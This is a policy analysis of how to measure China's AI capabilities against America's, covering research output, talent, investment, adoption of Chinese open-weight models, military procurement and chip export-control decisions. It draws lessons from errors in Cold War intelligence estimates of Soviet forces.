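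How joint papers are counted can change which country is ahead. A widely shared chart of papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, put mainland China's share at 44% and the United States' at 32% in 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). The chart gave every institution on a paper a full point, so a paper by four Chinese universities added four points to China's total, while a paper by one American company added one to the US total. When the analyst who made the chart instead split one point among each paper's institutions, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. Both shares fell, so the second count probably also included institutions outside the chart's top 50.

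Paper counts also miss much of the most important work. Companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, but Stanford HAI found that they produced only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Leading American developers now keep many of their methods secret, while Chinese developers publish more of theirs. Paper counts therefore probably make China look stronger relative to the United States than it is.

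Patents have a bigger quality problem. About 44% of Chinese AI patents still have not been cited by later patents ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. But the last two rows of the table exaggerate the difference in quality, because they cover different periods. The United States had 43% of new AI patents in 2015, and those patents have had much longer to be cited than the Chinese patents of 2024. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. Commerce could compare patents granted in the same year and count only citations from abroad.

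### Researchers

China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. A total like this depends on who counts as a researcher, and a new doctoral student adds as much to it as the founder of a leading laboratory. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, but its talent data leave out China.

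Analysts often use authors at NeurIPS, another leading conference, as a sample of the best researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that American institutions' share of these authors fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%. More recent data on where researchers studied suggest that China's share will keep growing. Nine of the ten universities where the most researchers at the 2025 conference had studied as undergraduates were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

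Two studies seem to disagree about whether Chinese researchers leave the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart found that most of the DeepSeek researchers who had spent five or more years in the United States had returned to China.

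The difference comes mainly from how they chose their samples. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had contributed to a Chinese company's research, so they were likely to find many who had gone back. Following everyone who was in the United States at the start is a better way to estimate how many leave. Even a small number of departures can include an important loss, though, as one of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI.

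### Private and state money

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cautions that Chinese state guidance funds complicate the comparison.

Guidance funds use government money to attract other investors. The size officials announce is often a target, and a fund may never raise the full amount or may spend it on something other than AI. If a national fund invests in a provincial one, an analyst who adds up the announcements counts the same money twice. Commerce would do better to count payments that AI companies received, although local governments don't always publish them.

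Some state support doesn't appear as investment. In *Two Loops*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. But data centres in these regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity, so a large subsidy may have produced little useful computing.

Spending on data centres and equipment is a better guide to future compute than investment in start-ups. The commission cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion in 2025 and China's major cloud providers less than $40 billion, a ratio of about nine to one. It also cites a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which would make the ratio less than four to one. The two estimates for China may differ partly because the lower one covers a list of cloud companies that does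 not name ByteDance, one of the largest users of AI chips in China.

Forecasts of spending go out of date quickly. The commission's paper, published in March 2026, gives a forecast of more than $400 billion for the four American companies that year. Its endnotes cite a February news story that puts the figure for "Big Tech" at $650 billion.

### Users, downloads and tokens

Measures of use disagree even more than measures of money. The commission cites Microsoft's estimates of how many people use AI, and estimates of visits to chatbot websites from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives a download figure from a House investigation. Fedasiuk's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) gives a share of "global AI workloads".

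| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI, second half of 2025 | US 28.3%, China 16.3% | Data for China are weaker |
| Visits to chatbot websites worldwide, August 2025 | 93% to American models | Leaves out phone apps |
| Downloads from the leading open-model website, year to late 2026 | 41% Chinese models | A download may never lead to use |
| "Global AI workloads", end of 2025 | 30% on Chinese models | Nobody can count private use |

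American models can lead in visits while Chinese ones do well in downloads, because most people use a chatbot on a website or phone and only developers download models. Downloads are also a poor measure of a model's importance, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while another's servers download a new copy every time they restart. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small one from ByteDance that captions videos.

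Token counts have a similar weakness. The Chinese government reported that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in late 2025, a 300-fold increase. But newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the average task needed ten times as many tokens by the end of that period, the number of tasks would have risen only 30-fold. The commission also warns that the Chinese figures are not comparable with American token data.

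### The House investigation

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They began with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. The companies gave the committees documents, written answers and internal evaluations of the models. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

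Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low threshold for a company of its size, so the 25 may include fairly minor uses.

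The committees reached five main findings. The first is that businesses in many parts of the American economy already rely on Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that outsiders cannot easily trace. The second is that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and American developers offer no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. The other three concern distillation, Beijing's deliberate use of open models to make other countries dependent, and growing security risks.

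Tracking the use of Chinese models is hard because a company can download one without signing a contract or paying anyone. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so an analyst looking at Chinese companies' sales would have missed both. A developer can also modify a model, rename it and put it in another product. The committees therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

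The investigation cannot establish what share of American companies use Chinese models, because the committees chose three companies as examples, and the commission had already named Airbnb as a Qwen user in March. A survey of randomly chosen businesses would be better evidence, and Commerce could run one through its Census Bureau. But many of Cursor's customers could not have answered correctly before its developer identified the Moonshot model, so a survey would work better if suppliers had to disclose the models they use.

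The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said that replacing one model could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Companies that have downloaded a model can also keep using it even if the developer raises prices or restricts access to newer versions.

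### Open models, factories and robots

The commission's *Two Loops* focuses more on what China gains from adoption than on the risks to American users. In the first loop, Chinese companies release open models, other developers improve them, and the improved versions attract more users. In the second, factories and robots use cheap AI models and produce data that developers can use to train better ones. Small models connect the two loops, because a factory can adapt one to a narrow task without many advanced chips.

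Good evidence supports the first loop. For example, ByteDance built its popular captioning model on one of Alibaba's. By the commission's count, the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of American ones grew from 213 to 622. A Chinese government office claimed 1,509 Chinese models in July 2025, but some counts treat every modified version as a new model.

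The evidence for the second loop is weaker. The commission describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI can help a factory, but not that the factory's data made later models better. Factories may also refuse to share data that could help a competitor. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Analysts could test the theory by comparing robots whose developers had access to large amounts of factory data with robots whose developers did not.

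Robot counts are also an imperfect measure of AI use, because many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use little or no AI. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW, and The Next Web puts its installation rate at nine times America's.

The China AI Power Report Act calls for information on humanoid robots, but no official count of them appears to exist for either China or the United States. Sales would be the easiest figure to collect, but they could include robots that dance at exhibitions, sit in university laboratories or need a person to control them remotely. A count of robots doing paid work, with the average time between human interventions, would be much more useful.

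### Military use

Analysts look for military use of AI mainly in procurement notices and research papers. A military unit may publish a tender with its requirements, and later a notice that names the winning supplier and the price. Analysts search these for the names of models and chips, and try to work out which unit is buying. IANS reports that the House committees found a July tender for a PLA cyber training facility that required the supplier to integrate DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Use on such a network would not appear in any public count of tokens or website visits.

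A purchase does not show that the military has a working capability. After delivery, the supplier has to connect the system to military data, the unit has to train people to use it, and commanders have to trust it. A unit that buys DeepSeek to analyse intelligence may use it to write memos instead. Later orders for maintenance or more copies are better evidence, and repeated use in exercises is better still, especially if the opposing side in the exercise is jamming communications.

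Research papers can show what military scientists are trying to do. Analysts identify authors who work at military universities or institutes, then check what they built and how they tested it. A program that picks out ships in a simulation may fail in bad weather with a damaged camera. Military universities also do much civilian research, so an author's employer alone proves little about whether the work is military.

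Both sources miss secret programmes, and a fall in the number of public tenders may mean only that the PLA has become more careful. Commerce could make its findings clearer by stating whether the PLA has sought, bought, tested or regularly used each system. It should apply the same labels to American systems, because neither country appears to publish a total for military AI use that would allow a fair comparison.

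### Wide adoption or the best model

Some analysts think a country can benefit more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues that US leadership will depend on whether AI "diffuses into every sector" and not on a single frontier model. Microsoft sells cloud services and AI tools to businesses, so it would profit from wider adoption. Still, Airbnb did not need the world's best model to answer customers' questions, and a slightly weaker model that thousands of factories use could raise output more than a better one that few can afford.

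Having the best model matters more when a small difference in ability decides whether a task is possible. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes a concern in Washington that China could gain an advantage in cyber capabilities if America lost its lead. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the best models wrote exploits that Kimi K3 never managed, and running more copies of it might not have produced them. A laboratory with the best model can also use it to speed up its research, which could extend its lead.

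Weaker models can do serious damage when anyone can download them. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026. Defenders therefore need to know how far capable models have spread, as well as which one is best.

For the next few years, the gap between the best American and Chinese models is probably more urgent for Congress to watch than adoption, because a new cyber capability can become dangerous within weeks, while factories take years to reorganise around AI. Adoption could matter more over a decade. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in China is little more than half the American share, so China is not clearly ahead on adoption either.

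## From findings to export-control decisions

Officials can use estimates of China's AI capabilities to decide how powerful a chip American companies may sell there, whether to approve a particular sale, which loophole to close first, and when a control has stopped being useful. They also have to judge what China would do with or without more chips, and most of the disagreement is about those judgements.

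### Setting limits and granting licences

Officials could reasonably set a limit by banning chips that are much better than the ones China can make in quantity. The limit would then depend on which Chinese chip they use for comparison. Epoch AI's figures imply a total processing performance of about 12,000 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, while the newer Ascend 950 has 8,000. The 910C relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, so an official who counted only what China could make by itself would choose a limit nearer 8,000. Nvidia's H200 has about 15,800 and would exceed both limits.

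The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, requires a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and requires Commerce to refuse the licence at 21,000 or more. Commerce must also refuse some chips because of their performance density, which is total processing performance divided by die area in square millimetres. The limit is 21, and Nvidia's H200 comes to about 19. Both refusal thresholds are a little above the H200 and well below Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so they seem to follow Nvidia's product range more closely than any estimate of what China can make.

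The H20 shows why officials need more than one measure of a chip's performance. Its processing score is about 2,400, low enough to avoid all of the bill's limits on processing. But the bill also requires a licence for chips whose memory moves 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20's memory moves about 4,000. An annual report that described Chinese chips only by their processing performance would not help officials decide where to set the memory limit.

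Licensing decisions depend on the quantity of chips as well as their quality. The January 2026 rule on the H200 limits shipments of each chip to 50% of its American sales, which would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, according to Lawfare. Exporters must also attest that their Chinese customers screen users to keep the military out. The cap helps protect American supply, but it would double if American sales doubled, regardless of how many chips Chinese factories were making.

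An estimate of China's existing compute would show how large the cap is by comparison. According to ChinaTalk's figures, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved could increase that total by nearly half.

### Choosing which loophole to close

The largest loophole isn't always the best one to close first, because buyers may find another way to get the same compute. Officials could compare new rules with a simple formula:

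compute removed = compute obtained through the loophole × share the rule would stop × share buyers could not replace

ChinaTalk's middle estimates are about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents rented abroad and 452,000 smuggled. Suppose one rule could stop half the rentals and another could stop half the smuggling. If Chinese companies replaced 60% of the lost rentals but only 20% of the lost smuggled chips, the rental rule would remove about 205,000 H100-equivalents and the smuggling rule about 181,000. The two rules would be almost equally useful, although more than twice as much computing power is rented as smuggled.

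The rental rule would work sooner, since it can cut off capacity that Chinese companies already use. A smuggling rule affects only future shipments, because chips that have reached China will stay there. But the smuggling estimate is so uncertain that better data could reverse the ranking.

### Foreign availability

A control may stop working when the other country can get the item elsewhere or make it at home. The term for this in US law is foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department had to keep reviewing whether countries could get controlled goods from outside the United States. If the quantity and quality of those goods were enough to make a national security control ineffective, Commerce had to stop requiring licences, unless the President found that this would harm national security. In 1989 Commerce used the test to lift controls on sales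 of many desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, despite objections from the Defense Department.

The 1979 act later lapsed, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of it, imposes a weaker duty. Commerce must have a process for assessing foreign availability and a "mechanism to address that disparity". Instead of dropping the control, officials could ask the foreign supplier's government to adopt the same restriction.

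Commerce's regulations define the test's terms. An item is available to a country if the country makes it or can get it from a third country. Comparable quality includes performance, maintenance and service life. For a country such as China, a sufficient quantity means enough to meet its military needs.

Under that last definition, a control meant only to keep AI chips from the Chinese military could fail the test even if it was slowing Chinese AI development considerably. Huawei's estimated 800,000 chips in 2025 may be more than the military needs but far too few for China's AI companies.

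Commerce applied the test to Chinese production in 2015. It found that China had a domestic source of comparable plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into wafers, and it dropped the licence requirement. In 2022 and 2023 the government restricted advanced etching machines again, as part of a broader effort to limit China's chip industry. A finding of foreign availability can therefore become outdated when the technology or the purpose of the control changes.

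An exporter probably could not use the formal procedure to challenge the controls on AI chips, because the procedure covers national security controls and Commerce lists these chips under "regional stability". Officials can still apply the same reasoning. Chinese suppliers do not appear to offer an equivalent to the H200, since the Ascend 950 has about half its processing performance and Huawei cannot meet demand. The H20 was a closer case because the Ascend 910C could do about five times as much arithmetic, although the H20 had faster memory and ran Nvidia's software.

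### One low figure, two policies

Suppose the first annual report finds that Chinese factories made the equivalent of 450,000 H200s in a year, and Nvidia wants to sell China another 900,000. Supporters of denial would object that the sale would triple China's new supply. Supporters of the sale, such as David Sacks, could accept the same figure and still prefer to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips. Each side needs extra premises:

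| Policy | Extra premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Chinese developers are short of compute | How much more they pay than American buyers for the same chips |
| Deny | They could not replace the chips elsewhere | Changes in smuggling and foreign rentals after a refusal |
| Deny | More chips would help the military or the best AI models | What earlier buyers did with their chips |
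| Sell | Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's | Cancelled orders and unsold stock at Huawei |
| Sell | Dependence would last | How many developers still write for Nvidia's CUDA software, and state spending on alternatives |
| Sell | America would keep a large enough lead | Installed compute and the capability gap |

The case for selling Nvidia chips to China assumes that they would replace Huawei's, which is its weakest premise in the short run. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each Nvidia H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Sales could still hurt Huawei later, for example by giving developers less reason to rewrite their programs for its Ascend chips.

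Dependence also requires the Chinese government's cooperation. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The government is therefore unlikely to let Nvidia dominate the market for long, although it may allow imports until domestic supply improves.

The same chips can serve civilian and military uses, but China's military could probably meet its most urgent needs with a small part of the country's own output. Large imports would matter more to companies that train advanced models and serve them to millions of users. Supporters of denying chip exports therefore make a weak argument when they cite military use. For example, Brian Mast, the House sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, assumes that chips sold for civilian use in China will serve its military too, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST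 IN* (2026).

Low Chinese chip output strengthens the case for denying exports over the next year or two, provided that Chinese companies cannot easily replace the chips through smuggling or rentals. The case is less clear over ten years, because denial gives Chinese companies a strong reason to invest in their own suppliers.

### The H20, H200 and Blackwell decisions

When the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed the decision in July, a month after Commerce gave Congress its estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

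Before deciding in December to allow H200 sales, the administration considered higher estimates, which held that Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026. These suggested that a refusal would lose Nvidia business without depriving China of much. Since the previous decision to sell had followed a low official estimate, the administration's view of Huawei's output probably wasn't decisive, though it may have had good reasons both times.

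President Trump kept Blackwell chips out of the H200 decision, though he had earlier suggested he might allow a weakened version. Chinese companies can partly make up for this by buying more H200s. About 3.4 H200s match the processing performance of one Blackwell B300.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% and that Chinese competitors had benefited. The drop in share is good evidence of harm to Nvidia but poor evidence about China's total compute, because Nvidia's share could halve while Chinese companies had far fewer chips than they wanted.

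Few H200 sales followed at first. BIS granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia got less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Assuming $25,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales there in the third quarter equal about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number BIS approved. Sales could have started slowly because Chinese companies did not need the chips, or because Beijing or the licence conditions deterred them.

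Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that Democrats had let critical technology leave the country under President Biden and that Trump had created the strictest export-control system in modern history. An annual report could inform this dispute by listing how much processing power each administration had licensed for sale to China.

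Critics of tighter controls worry more about American companies. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google argue that new restrictions would slow innovation and help foreign competitors. In a November opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Beijing objects to the controls themselves. Its embassy said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

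### The three chip-control acts

The negotiated defence bill of 8 December 2026 includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first, had failed to get into the previous year's defence bill. The mood changed after senators questioned Jensen Huang about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China illegally.

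#### AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act also contains the defence bill's licence requirement for remote access.

FDD Action (2026) compares the 30-day review to the process for arms sales, which has never stopped a sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, would require Congress to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days to block a sale. The President could veto the resolution, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the President wanted.

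The two introduced versions would also require Commerce to refuse every licence for a covered chip until 14 days after it sent Congress a national strategy. The strategy would have to compare China's estimated chip production with American and allied production. It would also have to answer two questions central to the dispute over sales: whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips, and how capable its AI would be if it relied entirely on domestic chips and equipment.

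Neither version sets a deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell chips would have a strong reason to finish it, but could also rush it or shape it to support sales. The House version assigns the production estimate to the Director of National Intelligence, which is a useful safeguard. The Senate version has Commerce write the strategy in coordination with the Director, so the department that grants the licences would have more control over the evidence for them.

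For each licence, Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead in installed processing power. Almost any sale to China would reduce that lead slightly, so Commerce would need to decide how large a reduction counts as harm. To measure the reduction, it would need a good estimate of China's installed compute. Press accounts of the negotiated text do not mention the strategy or these certifications, so the final version may differ.

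#### Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced would also make exporters report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

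These checks would give Commerce much better data on smuggling, including how many chips had stopped responding. But they would not show who was using a chip remotely, and they would miss older chips that lack the necessary software. The industry groups told congressional leaders that the bill would make foreign customers less willing to trust American products. Faisal reports that Nvidia has nevertheless said it will require some foreign cloud companies to adopt software that can track its processors.

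#### MATCH Act

The Senate version of the MATCH Act, as introduced, would have the Commerce and State Departments ask allied governments to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to equipment from that country's companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects to make about 20% of its revenue in China this year.

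Negotiators softened the final text so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. Shepardson and Freifeld cite former White House official Chris McGuire as saying the act would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy.

To choose the right tools, officials need to know which machines China cannot make or get from another country. The China AI Power Report Act would call for this information, but the report might arrive too late. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, while the first China AI report would be due after 180 days. If both acts became law on the same day and both periods began then, the allies' deadline would pass a month before the report was due.

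### Why it is hard to measure the effect of controls

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the export controls. Suppose Chinese companies make 1.5 million AI chips in a year. Without the controls, Huawei might have ordered its chips from TSMC and sold 3 million, or Chinese companies might have bought from Nvidia and left Huawei to sell only 500,000. The controls would have halved Chinese output in the first case and tripled it in the second, but the annual report would show 1.5 million in both.

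Comparing the periods before and after a new rule can also mislead. Buyers often stockpile when they expect restrictions, as China did with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Imports then rise just before the rule and fall afterwards, which exaggerates its effect on trade. Factories can keep using the stockpile, which hides the rule's effect on production. China's chip subsidies also began years before the 2022 controls, so analysts cannot attribute all of its later progress to the controls.

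The H200 sales might offer a better comparison, because some Chinese companies received the chips and others did not. Analysts could check whether the recipients trained larger models or bought fewer Huawei chips. But the richest and best-connected companies probably bought first, and they might have done better even without the chips.

Prices are more reliable evidence on a narrower question, whether the controls are limiting China's supply of AI hardware. If the same Nvidia server costs $300,000 in America and $450,000 in China on the same day, and taxes and transport don't explain the difference, the controls are probably making it scarcer in China. Commerce could track this price gap every year, though it would not show how much the controls weaken Chinese models.

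Before each new rule takes effect, Commerce could also write down its predictions for measures such as China's chip output, foreign rentals and server prices a year later, with the rule and without it. Congress could never check the predictions for the scenario without the rule. But if Commerce's predictions for the scenario with the rule kept turning out wrong, members would have good reason to doubt its claims about what the controls had achieved.

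## Errors, delays and political pressure: the record of such assessments

Congress has never received a yearly report on China's AI, so nobody can check how accurate such reports are. The nearest precedent is the Cold War, when American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet forces and military spending every year. Historians can now compare those estimates with what the Soviet Union really had. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, and *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by Garthoff, are accounts based on declassified documents. The CIA published both, and both are more favorable to the CIA than to the Air Force, but most of their numbers come from the original estimates.

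| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | No more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 350–450 missile launchers by mid-1963 | 91 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 missile launchers by mid-1963 | 91 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 missile launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| Team B, 1976 | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |

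These are some of the best-known cases, so the table does not show how often the agencies were wrong in general.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a supposed lead that became known as the missile gap. US intelligence agencies had made more accurate estimates before Sputnik. From 1954 to early 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet missiles to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was about right.

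In February 1960 the agencies forecast 140–200 launchers by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four. Its leaders had decided that their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for a better one. American analysts did not know this, saw test flights continuing, and assumed deployment would follow.

The error came mainly from a lack of evidence, since foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union and American spy planes had photographed only part of it. Worst-case reasoning made the error larger. Garthoff explains that analysts thought an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

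Institutional interests also influenced assessments. In 1960 the Air Force forecast about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. A high forecast would have helped the Air Force get money for its own missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy were competing for that money, so a low forecast suited them, although theirs was closer to the truth.

Analysts had reasons at the time to doubt the high forecasts. A panel of experts advising the CIA had expected 30–40 test flights by July 1959 but found there had been only 25. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

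Supporters of the high forecasts replied that the missiles must be in places nobody had photographed. This argument was reasonable at first but should have become less convincing as the photographs covered more of the country. But the Air Force raised its forecasts later in 1960, while the other agencies cut theirs. Readers can test a high estimate of Chinese chip output the way Inlow tested the missile forecasts, by asking how much memory, packaging and electricity that output would require.

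### A forecast that held up

The first fully successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. In June 1961 the agencies still forecast up to 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1964. By September they had enough new evidence to issue a replacement, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

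The new forecast was 75–125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The agencies explained their reasoning well enough for a reader to repeat it. They had found three launch complexes under construction and judged that each complex would typically have eight launchers. They then estimated how many complexes the Soviet Union would start by the end of 1961:

low forecast = 10 existing launchers + 8 complexes × 8 = 74

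high forecast = 25 existing launchers + 12 complexes × 8 = 121

They also disclosed that, by their estimate, they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The same document included the Air Force's dissent, which forecast about 250 launchers and gave reasons. One was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large missile force. This was weak evidence, because a government that is bluffing also behaves aggressively.

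The agencies still overestimated the existing Soviet force, which they put at 10–25 launchers. The CIA later concluded that there had been four in mid-1961. But the Soviet Union added about 87 launchers over the next two years, within the 64–96 that the calculation implied, so the forecast's success was not just due to two errors cancelling out. A later estimate, published by the State Department, gave 205–235 launchers for mid-1964, and Garthoff puts the actual number at 209.

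### The opposite mistake

Satellites let the agencies count existing missiles accurately but did not show how many the Soviet leaders planned to build. From 1963 to 1968, the long-range forecasts were too low every year. Even the Air Force's forecast of 600–900 launchers by 1970 was far below the actual 1,371.

Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, even if the United States had more. This was mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as you do. The analysts were thinking of American theories of deterrence, although the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles, many more than deterrence strictly required. They also could not understand why Moscow spent so much on air defences, because they measured those defences mainly against American long-range bombers. Moscow was also worried about the other air forces around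 its borders.

A reader could have noticed by 1967 that the forecasts were low. The Soviet Union had nearly 700 launchers by the middle of that year, already the top of the range the agencies had forecast for 1970.

### Team B

The low forecasts gave critics a good reason to distrust the agencies. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the same secret evidence and write competing estimates. Of the three panels, collectively called Team B, two dealt with technical questions and one with Soviet objectives.

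The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that an outside review was a legitimate idea and that the technical panels had been useful. But the panel on objectives represented only one segment of expert opinion, and the committee thought this had predetermined the result. The intelligence agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to argue with prestigious outsiders, and somebody leaked the dispute to the press.

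The panel on objectives assessed much more than Soviet intentions. It forecast more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union built, and a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It also expected the arms build-up to continue without economic limits, but growth in Soviet military spending had begun to slow in 1974, two years before the panel wrote. American agencies did not settle on that date until 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

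Team B also considered it ominous that the agencies had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound. A small secret laboratory might leave no trace, unlike a project with 500,000 construction workers. But if analysts treat both evidence and its absence as signs of danger, nothing can lower their estimate. Members of Congress can guard against this by asking analysts what evidence would change their minds.

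Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Senator Gary Hart, in separate comments on the committee's report, called the exercise a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is more sympathetic and argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. One was the habit of studying each weapons programme in isolation. An AI report with sixteen components could easily have the same fault, for example by describing chip factories in one chapter and memory factories in another without calculating how many chips the two could supply together.

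A department that wants outside criticism of its AI estimates should follow the example of the technical panels. It could give a chip engineer, a former export-control official and a sceptical economist the same evidence and ask each for a numerical estimate.

### The cost of Soviet defence

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet gross national product that went to defence. An earlier CIA report, *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, had put the share at less than 8% and falling. After the revision, the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put it at 11–13%, almost unchanged from 1967 to 1977.

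The agency had not suddenly discovered thousands of tanks. It estimated the burden roughly like this:

share of the economy = (quantity of weapons and activities × cost of each) ÷ total output

Most of the revision came from higher cost estimates, because Soviet factories were less efficient than the CIA had believed. The size of the Soviet economy was also uncertain. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later charged that the agencies had misjudged its size and growth for thirty years, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg. If the economy was smaller than they thought, the same military spending was a larger share of it.

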